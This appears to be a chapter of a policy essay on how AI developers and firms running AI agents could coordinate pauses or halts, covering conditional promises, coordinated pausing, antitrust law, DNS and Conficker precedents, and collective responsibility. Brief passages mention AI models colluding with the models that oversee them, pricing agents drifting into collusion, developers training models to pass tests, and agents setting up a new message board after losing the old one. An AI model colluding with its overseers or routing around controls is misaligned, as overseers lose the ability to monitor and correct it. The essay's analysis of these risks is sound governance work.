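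Some safety researchers who broke with Anthropic in 2026 argue that the company has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If they are right, Anthropic helped create the race that it now gives as a reason for not stopping alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of this criticism. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

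Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes slow down when no promise requires it. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to an incident (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which hints that a short delay need not alarm investors. However, the shares had been trading for less than a month, and other news could have moved them.

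The delay supports the defenders' claim that Anthropic can still restrain itself, but it does little to solve an assurance problem. Anthropic alone decided when the delay would start and how long it would last, so rivals could not have counted on it in advance.

### Which problems a conditional promise can solve

In the assurance problem from earlier, each of five firms loses 10 unless at least three slow their agents, and slowing costs a firm 4. Suppose every firm promises to slow its agents once two others have slowed theirs. If no firm has slowed when the risk crosses the trigger, no firm is obliged to start, and each loses 10 even though all five have kept their promises.

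The promises work if they form a chain. Firm A could promise to slow whatever happens, B to slow once one other firm has, and C once two others have. A slows first, B and C follow, and together they avert the harm. But without A's promise, neither B nor C slows. The chain may also take too long. If a firm needs 20 minutes to confirm that another has slowed, C slows 40 minutes after A.

Making the promise depend on signatures is safer. Each firm promises to slow when the trigger fires if at least two others have signed the same promise. Crowdfunding works similarly, since backers pay only if enough people pledge. The firms then know before the emergency whether the promise applies, and no firm has to go first. If exactly three firms have signed, none has a reason to cheat, because a firm that doesn't slow saves 4 but loses 10.

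Free-riding is harder to solve. Suppose that, in the earlier free-riding example, a promise takes effect only if all five firms sign. Each firm then has a good reason to sign, since nobody gains anything without its signature. But when the trigger fires, a firm that breaks its promise while the others keep theirs is 2 better off than if it had kept its own. To deter this, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be more than 2.

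Conditional promises are unsuitable when only one firm needs to act. If each firm promises to report a malicious tool if another firm does, no firm has to report it. An unconditional promise from one named firm would work better.

Anthropic's second promise is to match its rivals if all of them are careful. If every developer made only this promise, they could all end up waiting for one another. Anthropic's first promise could prevent this, but only when one developer is clearly ahead.

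The third promise is easier to trigger because one competitor with a better safeguard is enough. Amodei describes a similar effect in recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He has an interest in saying so, and even if he is right, the effect probably spreads popular and fairly cheap practices more easily than an expensive pause.

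### Matching and checking the conditions

Firms also need to agree on what counts as a comparable step. In the transmission-line example, the line is safe if A, B and C stop all their agents. But if each stops only half of its agents because it considers that comparable to the others' steps, 70% of all agents stay active and the line can still fail. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' "overall risk reduction posture", as far as it can tell, so it decides for itself what is comparable.

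Common measures would help. OpenAI's leaders called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Anthropic's delay. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a common threshold. They did not specify the first threshold or what evidence a developer would need to pass it.

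Even a precise condition is of little use if rivals cannot check it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data when it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's threshold requires a speed-up by a factor of 2, and the company had reported less than that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

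According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. But those same developers would need to know whether a conditional promise applied. An independent body could tell them only "yes" or "no" and keep the details secret, but in this case even METR was unsure of the answer.

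None of these conditions would help in the five-firm marketplace, because none of the three companies' frameworks has an interaction-level trigger. Anthropic's four thresholds all describe what AI systems can do or how people use them. Google's covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated research and misalignment. OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it can test models for a capability that closely matches the harm, which makes risks between agents hard to include. Its closest category is a research category for models that undermine safeguards, for example by colluding with the models that oversee them.

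A wrong price could therefore spread among agents built on ordinary models without triggering any of Anthropic's three promises. Delaying the next model would not stop agents that were already trading.

### A clause for the five-firm marketplace

The five firms could instead sign a clause along these lines:

> This promise takes effect once firms responsible for at least 70% of purchases by value have signed it. If the operator announces that a pricing error has reached agents responsible for a quarter of purchases, every signatory will, within two minutes, stop its agents from placing new bids. After ten minutes, the operator will publish which signatories have stopped. If those signatories normally account for less than 70% of purchases, any signatory may resume. Otherwise, all signatories will wait until the operator announces that the error is fixed, but for no more than an hour.

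The 70% figure comes from the earlier epidemic model, in which the error dies out once more than half of all activity stops. Three of the five equal firms account for 60% of activity, which leaves little room for other firms to pick up the work they stop. A 70% minimum would work even if the remaining firms picked up a quarter of the signatories' work, but four of the five firms would have to sign.

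The operator's announcement gives every firm the same trigger at the same moment. Measuring purchases by value makes the trigger harder to distort with idle accounts. Setting it at a quarter instead of half gives the firms more time and catches smaller outbreaks, but it also causes more false alarms, which makes the one-hour limit important.

"No new bids" is a crude response, but it means the same thing for every firm, and the operator can check it almost immediately. Checking it is far easier than METR's task at Anthropic because the operator already sees the bids and doesn't need anyone's research secrets. The firms would still need a rule for half-complete orders, since abandoning them could also do damage.

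The ten-minute check makes it cheaper to go first. Suppose the costs are the same as before, with 4 for a full hour's halt, and the halt works only if all the signatories stop. A firm that had to stay stopped for the whole hour would again need to be more than 40% confident in the others. If it can resume after ten minutes, a failed attempt costs it only about 0.67, while a successful one still leaves it 6 better off. If *p* is the chance that the others stop, stopping is worthwhile when

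6*p* > 0.67(1 − *p*), or *p* > 10%

This assumes that the cost builds up steadily and that the halt still prevents nearly all of the damage. But it suggests that a short initial step could get firms to act when a long one would not.

As a small first step, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models across the industry. Anthropic's trial does not depend on what its rivals do, so it gives them an example to follow but no assurance that Anthropic will continue.

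The marketplace clause has no penalty for a firm that signs and then keeps bidding. It may not need one when the problem is a wrong price, because each firm loses more from the cascade than from the halt, and the 70% rule would require all four signatories to stop. If all five firms signed, one could keep bidding and rely on the other four to stop, so a penalty such as suspension from the marketplace would be useful. Firms whose pricing agents had drifted into collusion would have little reason to sign.

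The clause also relies on the operator to detect the error, announce it and report honestly on who has stopped. Agents that meet on the open internet have no operator to do any of this.

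## Agreements to respond together

The clause for the five-firm marketplace is a small agreement between rivals. Researchers have given more thought to a larger kind, in which all the leading developers stop work when any one of them builds a dangerous model. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most developed plan of this kind, but it was designed for single models and would need a good deal of reworking to deal with failures between agents. Both kinds of agreement also carry a legal risk, because agreements between rivals to stop can violate competition law.

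### Coordinated pausing

The plan has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

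Pausing here means that developers would stop a training run, hold back the release of similar models, restrict access to those already in use and stop publishing related research. They also could not publish the weights of their most advanced models.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to make a developer pause.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends | Main weakness |
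|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | Developers can ignore it |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | It may break competition law, and a developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor, under a separate contract with each developer | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
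| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and developers may lobby to weaken them |

They think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept, and that governments should eventually require pauses by law. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that AI labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though agreeing with a survey statement does not commit anyone to pausing.

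A joint pause could make developers more honest about failed tests. In the earlier example of a race between developers, a developer lost 4 units by pausing alone but only 1 by pausing with everyone else, so it has less to lose by admitting to a failed test if its rivals must pause too. However, each rival then loses 1 because of another developer's model. Alaga and Schuett hope this would encourage developers to share what they know about safety. Careful developers might also leave the scheme if a careless member kept failing tests.

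Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence that their plan would work, and they leave open how dangerous a test result must be and which models count as "similar". They also warn that one developer outside the scheme might be enough to cause severe harm. Members could train their models to pass the tests, or deploy a different version from the one the auditor saw. A leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and a trailing one might do so to catch up. Developers could also keep improving their algorithms during a pause, then make a sudden jump in capability when it ended. Alaga and Schuett are still cautiously optimistic that developers could overcome the practical obstacles.

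### When no single model fails

In the marketplace cascade, every agent's model might pass every test. The first step of the plan would then detect no problem, and the second would identify no one. The third step applies to developers of similar models, but the firms that matter are those whose agents deal with one another. Alaga and Schuett mention in a footnote that tests of how well AI systems cooperate could also trigger a pause, but they leave this for later work.

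Halting training would not help much either, so slowing deployed agents, a small part of the original plan, becomes the main part. Deployers therefore have to join the agreement. A developer that cuts off a model stops every agent built on it, including those doing payroll or booking hospital appointments, while a deployer can stop just its purchasing agents.

The agreement also has to specify how much each firm should slow down. In the epidemic model of the marketplace, each agent that adopts the wrong price passes it on to an average of two others. Suppose an agent passes the error on every five minutes, and its owner's checks catch it after ten. If every firm slows its agents to 40% of their normal speed, each agent passes the error on every 12.5 minutes, so it reaches an average of 0.8 others before the checks catch it. The cascade then dies out without any agent having to stop.

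However, this mild measure needs all five firms. If four slow down and the fifth does not, the average is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.04

and the error keeps spreading, if only just. Three firms could bring the average down to 0.8 by stopping completely, provided that nobody picked up their work. The agreement could therefore start with a slowdown for everyone and turn it into a full stop if some firm had not joined within a few minutes.

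The order in which agents slow down matters because some have more influence than others. The operator's records might show whose bids the other agents follow most, and those agents should slow down first. Agents that buy urgent goods, such as medicines, could go last. It would also be risky for every buyer to stop bidding at once, since the sellers' agents might react by slashing their prices, which would be a second cascade.

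Whoever declares the emergency should gain nothing from it. The danger of someone triggering a halt dishonestly is greater here than in Alaga and Schuett's plan, where a pause at least requires a failed test. In the marketplace, a firm might set off the monitor with a few bad bids. If it had already bought its supplies for the month, the halt would hurt only its rivals. The operator is the natural choice to declare the emergency, and it could investigate afterwards who had caused it. If the error spread across several marketplaces, an auditor with data from all the operators could do the job instead.

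The same body could lift the measure, ideally in stages, because agents that still have the wrong price in memory might restart the cascade if they all came back at once. But the first firm to return can buy while its rivals wait, so firms might have to draw lots for the order of return. Stock exchanges avoid this problem by reopening for everyone at once after a circuit breaker has halted trading. The measure should expire automatically unless someone renews it, because otherwise a firm that benefits from it will find reasons to prolong it.

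### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons behind them.

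Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could see a joint pause as an output limit and condemn it per se, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The legal risk depends on the form of the pause. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because a firm that decides alone has made no agreement. A formal pausing agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but one firm's failed test would still reduce another firm's output, so a court might treat the contracts as an agreement between the firms.

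The commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties that make a pause work also make it easier to attack in court, because they help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. In an assurance problem, a plaintiff's lawyer would first ask for the documents that would give each firm confidence in the others.

The rule of reason may not protect a pause either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and an industry cannot defend itself by arguing otherwise. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But the prospect of years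 of litigation, triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy, could still deter companies from an agreement that would have survived in court.

Acting alone can be hard to distinguish from agreeing with a rival. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building AI with general human abilities first. The promise to stop competing is OpenAI's own decision, but assisting the rival presumably requires the rival's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output.

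Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to lower the risk. Developers could make their promises separately, without discussing them. They could report a dangerous capability without mentioning a pause, or let an auditor report it. They should not set prices or punish firms that stay out. These precautions seem sensible, but most also make it harder for a firm to know what its rivals will do.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly bans agreements that restrict competition. It explicitly exempts those that bring enough benefits, pass a fair share of them to consumers, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. A joint pause would have to meet all four conditions to qualify.

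### Is a one-hour halt different?

A short halt to stop a spreading error is probably easier to defend under antitrust law than a pause in development, though no court seems to have ruled on one. The halt's length is not the main reason, since competitors that fix prices for only an hour have still fixed prices.

The purpose of the agreement matters more. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things. The association still lost. A marketplace also needs common rules, and competition in it works badly if prices result from a misread label. The five firms could therefore argue that their halt restores competition. Developers that pause their research come closer to the engineers'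 argument that competition is too dangerous.

It would also help if the marketplace operator made the halt a rule, rather than the five firms agreeing to it among themselves. Each firm would then accept the same terms as every other user, and the firms would not need to discuss their plans with each other.

But the five firms are buyers, and buyers that stop bidding together can push prices down, as a buyers' cartel does. A monitor that fires when prices jump would halt purchases just when the firms most want lower prices, so sellers would have good reason to be suspicious. A fixed trigger, a strict time limit and an operator that does not gain from lower prices would make the halt more credible. The penalty in the earlier clause, suspension from the marketplace, also needs care, because suspending a signatory that broke its own promise seems easier to defend than punishing a firm that never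 signed.

Two existing statutes offer partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. A one-hour halt would fit that description much better than an open-ended pause. The second, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law. It might protect a firm that warns its rivals about a malicious tool, but it would not cover an agreement to stop trading.

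### The calls for coordination in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic revived the idea of a joint pause with *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that build their own successors. The essay says a pause would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped, and they would need to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic did not quite promise to take part, but wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so.

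Verification is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly kept training could take the lead.

The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The petition asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The text, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, describes this as an "option to buy time".

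The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects comments from signatories, who disagreed about what they wanted. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. So the petition shows that many people inside rival companies recognised an assurance problem but had not agreed on how to solve it.

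In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers also urged developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. They did not want to wait for governments because they expected them to move more slowly than the technology.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI capabilities to grow more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), the essay asked the leading companies to agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments. The essay also ranked possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing before release; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; and a full pause.

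Amodei also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Much of their case relies on Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly welcoming Amodei's proposals on the day he published them.

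These are only allegations, and a court may well decide that a few approving posts are not an agreement. But the public promises that create common knowledge among firms also give plaintiffs their evidence. The plaintiffs say they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

An antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration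 later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Some critics who want more regulation share this suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set the limits for everyone. His objection is serious because rules that slow the leaders could also make it harder for a smaller company to catch up.

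Guidance from the competition authorities would be a more modest step. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and opened a public inquiry in 2026 into whether to replace them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November 2026 whether safety cooperation needed special protection, for its report *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, and one said industries had long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Many still wanted guidance, perhaps through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department comments on a specific plan before companies carry it out. A marketplace operator could already request such a letter about its halt rule.

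In Europe, the nearest precedents concern the environment. In 2023 the European Commission added a chapter on sustainability agreements to its guidelines for competitors. That year the UK's Competition and Markets Authority also published guidance on environmental agreements and invited firms to seek informal advice on their plans. Neither authority appears to have issued anything similar for AI safety.

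By early December 2026 the companies had taken several steps separately but had not announced a binding agreement to pause together. Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman had said OpenAI would do the same. By mid-November both companies had appointed these evaluators, who could eventually help verify a pause.

Amodei's second essay, in November, put more weight on legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. A law would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal order to stop is not conspiring with its rivals. But none of the five principles is specifically about failures between agents.

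### The 2008 repair of the internet's naming system

On at least two occasions, rival internet companies have acted together more successfully than AI companies have, although neither occasion involved AI.

The domain name system, or DNS, turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a fast way to plant false answers in it. An attacker could have used this to send a bank's customers to a fake copy of its website. The weakness was in the design of DNS, so most major DNS software had it.

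Kaminsky contacted Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used DNS software, and on 31 March sixteen experts met at Microsoft's headquarters. They agreed on a fix and a common release date. Microsoft, Cisco, Vixie's organisation and others prepared patches for their own software, while CERT, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, alerted other suppliers. The patches came out together on 8 July.

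Before the patch, a forger had to guess a number with 65,536 possible values. The patched software also sent each request from a randomly chosen port, a numbered channel, which raised the number of combinations to as many as four billion. This made forgery much harder but not impossible.

Kaminsky had asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw for a month, but the details leaked after 13 days and attack code soon followed. Apple did not release its patch until 31 July. Operators were also slow to install the patches. In the first days, 86% of people who used Kaminsky's online test had a vulnerable server, and by 24 July about half still did.

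Each patch protected the people who installed it whatever other suppliers did, so this was not a hard case of premise 2. The companies had to coordinate because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, so a supplier that released its patch early would have endangered its rivals' customers. Releasing the patches on a common date solved this problem without requiring any company to give up sales.

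### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It began to spread in November 2008 through Windows computers that lacked a recent patch. Every day, infected machines generated a list of 250 domain names and checked them for instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of these names to take control.

Researchers worked out how the Conficker worm generated domain names, so they could predict each day's list. Some began registering the names at their own expense. In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition that became known as the Conficker Working Group. It included ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, and registries, security companies, universities and volunteers. The registries blocked the predicted names or handed them to researchers, who used them to count infected machines. Security companies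 analysed the worm and produced tools to remove it. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the people who wrote the worm.

The malware's authors responded in March by putting a new version on many infected machines. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk). ICANN and the volunteers had less than a month to persuade registries around the world to block these names, and most registries did. This was a weakest-link problem, because one careless registry could have let the malware's authors reach infected machines. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so a single missed name would have reached about 1% of the machines per day. But the new version also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another.

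The authors used that route in April to install software that sent spam and sold fake antivirus protection. Blocking every name could not have prevented this. Millions of machines also stayed infected, because registries had no way to repair other people's computers. The group's own review, *Lessons Learned* (2011), said the group's main success was keeping the authors from making full use of the infected machines, and its main failure was being unable to clean them. The review also found that the US government had contributed little.

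The response to Conficker is the better counterexample to a strong version of premise 3. No single registry could stop the people behind the worm, yet registries in many countries cooperated without a treaty or court order binding them all. They had little to lose, since almost nobody wanted to buy the domain names they blocked, which were random strings of letters.

### What AI agents may lack

In both cases, cooperating required little sacrifice from the companies, and none of them profited from the flaw or the worm. A one-hour marketplace halt might also require little sacrifice, but giving up collusive profits or pausing development for months would require much more.

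The companies also understood the problem. Anyone could test whether a server had the DNS flaw, and researchers could calculate exactly which domain names Conficker would try. A cascade among AI agents, by contrast, may have no single flaw to repair, and firms may disagree about whether it is a failure.

A few organisations controlled the most important points. A handful of suppliers maintained most DNS software, and each top-level domain had one registry. Marketplace operators and large developers have similar power over agents, but it would be harder to find anyone with such power over agents that people host themselves. Even control of the right points can fail if the other side finds a way round them, as Conficker's operators did. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they set up a new message board within days of losing the old one.

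Competition law was less of an obstacle because the companies were repairing products and blocking names that attackers might use, which didn't require anyone to agree to sell less. For AI agents, an agreement to repair a shared flaw or remove a malicious tool would be close to these precedents, but an agreement to stop trading or training would not.

Time may be the biggest difference. The DNS experts had more than three months between their meeting and the release, and the Conficker group had a few weeks even in the most hurried phase of its response. Both groups could therefore form after someone had found the problem, and rely on people who already knew and trusted one another. Firms that face a cascade lasting minutes would have to choose the participants, write the rules and connect the alarms beforehand. That preparation would also give a plaintiff much clearer evidence of an agreement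 than an improvised response would.

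## Who has a duty to act

According to premise 4, nobody has the duty or the power to act in the firms' place or to make them act. Whether anybody has a duty is a moral question that applies to the five firms as well as to outsiders. A firm that ignores the alarm can easily offer the excuse that pausing its agents would have made no difference.

### The excuse that one firm makes no difference

The inefficacy argument, as Gunnemyr (2021) calls it in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, is that if your act does not change the outcome, the outcome gives you no reason to refrain.

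The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers with one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but by the end the pain is severe. In a second version, each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" act just as wrongly as before. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody.

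Parfit also proposed identifying the set as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if all of them had acted differently. In the transmission-line example, any three of the five firms could have saved the line by pausing. Ten groups of three pass this test, and each firm belongs to six of them. Every firm therefore shares in the wrong, but the test does not determine which three should have paused.

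It also does not show that firm A would achieve anything by pausing alone. A might no longer be complicit, but the line could still fail. Pausing may also stop useful work, such as buying gloves for a hospital, whereas torturers give up nothing of value by stopping.

### Kagan's reply from expected effects

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) tried to show that such acts are wrong because of their own likely effects. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes the suffering of 25 more chickens. A customer who does not know how many have sold therefore causes the suffering of one chicken on average.

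More generally, suppose *n* people act, their acts bring a total benefit *g* and a total harm *B*, and one unknown act triggers all the harm. The expected value of each act is then

*g*/*n* − *B*/*n*

which is negative whenever the harm is greater than the benefit.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier assurance problem, in which slowing costs a firm 4 and each firm loses 10 unless three slow. If A counts everyone's losses, slowing could save 50, so A should slow if the chance that exactly two others will slow is above 4/50, or 8%. If A gives each rival the same independent chance of slowing, A should slow when that chance is between about 13% and 87%. Self-interest alone did not justify slowing at any value of that chance.

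But the argument relies on A not knowing how close the threshold is. Kagan imagines a light above the butcher's counter that turns yellow when the next purchase will trigger an order. While the light is green, a customer can buy a chicken knowing that it will make no difference. The operator's live figures could work like this light. If A can see that the other four firms are still trading and has no reason to expect them to stop, Kagan's argument gives it no reason to stop first. The live figures that help firms respond together can therefore also give each firm an excuse to keep trading.

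*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) criticises arguments like Kagan's. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), one of Budolfson's points is that people may know about buffers in a supply chain, and can then be much more confident that they are far from the threshold than the average suggests.

A might influence its rivals by going first. If two of them follow, the group saves 50 and gives up 12. If neither does, A loses 4 and gains nothing. Going first is worthwhile if A has at least about a 10% chance of persuading them. Once two other firms have stopped, the light is yellow and A has no excuse for continuing.

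### Nefsky's objection

Kagan accepts that his calculation would fail for a harm with no trigger. In his version of the torture case, the victim cannot tell 777 switches from 778. Kagan still argues that there must be a trigger somewhere, because the victim feels no pain with every switch off and agony with every switch on, so at least one step in between must feel different.

Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that this does not follow, because pain may have no sharp boundaries, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. She calls the general difficulty "the Problem of Collective Harm". *What Is the Point of Helping?* agrees with her that Kagan's approach is untenable. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the view that such cases are always misdescribed, and that either many acts each make a very small difference or a few acts make a large one.

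This dispute matters less for most harms from interacting agents than for pain. A transmission line either fails or stays in service. A customer who overpays by a cent is a cent poorer, whether or not they notice. The objection is stronger for gradual harms to people's experience, such as when a shared service becomes slightly more frustrating with every agent that joins.

Nefsky's own answer, from a 2017 paper, is more useful for the threshold case. She argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Roughly, A's pause can help as long as the firms might still prevent the harm but might also fail because too few of them pause. A then has a reason to pause even if four firms end up pausing and only three were needed. It has no such reason once its rivals are certain to carry on.

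*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) also concludes that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever you do, refusing to join in is pointless and the fault lies with them.

But all five firms can say this about one another. Donald Regan pointed out in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) that everyone in a group can do the best thing given what the others do, and the group can still end up with a bad result. If all five firms are running their agents, each is right that pausing alone would be a waste. Regan's solution was that people should find out who else is willing to cooperate, then do their part in the best plan available to that group. For the firms, much of this duty applies before the trigger is crossed.

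### Can an unorganised group have a duty?

In 1970 Virginia Held argued that a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act. In her example, strangers on an underground train watch one passenger attack another. Together they could stop the attacker at little risk, and it is obvious what they should do, so Held argued that we can blame them as a group for doing nothing.

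In Held's second case, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building, but they disagree about how to help, and he dies. The right method was not obvious, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing it. But they could have agreed on a way to decide, and Held thought we can blame them for failing to form an organised group.

A fast cascade resembles the second case. While a wrong price is spreading, the firms have no time to discuss who should slow down, so it would be harsh to blame them for failing to come up with a plan in ten minutes. But they may have traded in the same marketplace for months, with lawyers and engineers who could have prepared a plan in advance, which makes them easier to blame than Held's strangers.

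Schmid, in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, argues that whether strangers share a responsibility depends on their practical knowledge of what they should be doing together, not on whether they are organised. On this view, a clear halt rule changes what we can blame firms for, because firms that know everyone should stop bidding within two minutes can no longer say they did not know what to do together.

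The main objection to a group duty is that only an agent that can consider a duty and decide to act on it can have one. Firm A can do this through its managers and board, but "the five firms" have no way to decide anything as a group. Kagan questions whether each member would inherit a group's duty even if the group had one, and what a member should do if that duty conflicted with its own.

In a 2013 paper, Stephanie Collins accepts that an unorganised group cannot have duties, but argues that its members can each have a duty to help form a group that can. If strangers on a beach can save a drowning swimmer only by working together, each should take steps towards organising a rescue, adjusting them to what the others do. Once they have a way to decide together, the new group has the duty to carry out the rescue.

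Others think the objection is too strict. Anne Schwenkenbecher, for example, argues that several people can hold a duty jointly without becoming a new agent, much as two people can share a duty to lift a beam that neither could lift alone.

Collins's view fits the marketplace well because each firm is already an organised agent, so nobody has to settle whether the five together are one. It also makes blame easier to divide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out Joel Feinberg's distinction between groups in which every member contributed through some fault and groups whose fault does not divide among the members. In the cascade, the five firms seem to be the second kind of group, since only C's agent made a mistake. But if each firm had a duty to help build a joint halt and none helped, each can be blamed for its own failure.

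### The problem of many hands

Responsibility can also be hard to assign within an organisation. Dennis Thompson (1980) described this difficulty in government, where many officials contribute to decisions, and called it the problem of many hands. He preferred to ask what each person had contributed and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion, rather than blame whoever was at the top or the whole organisation.

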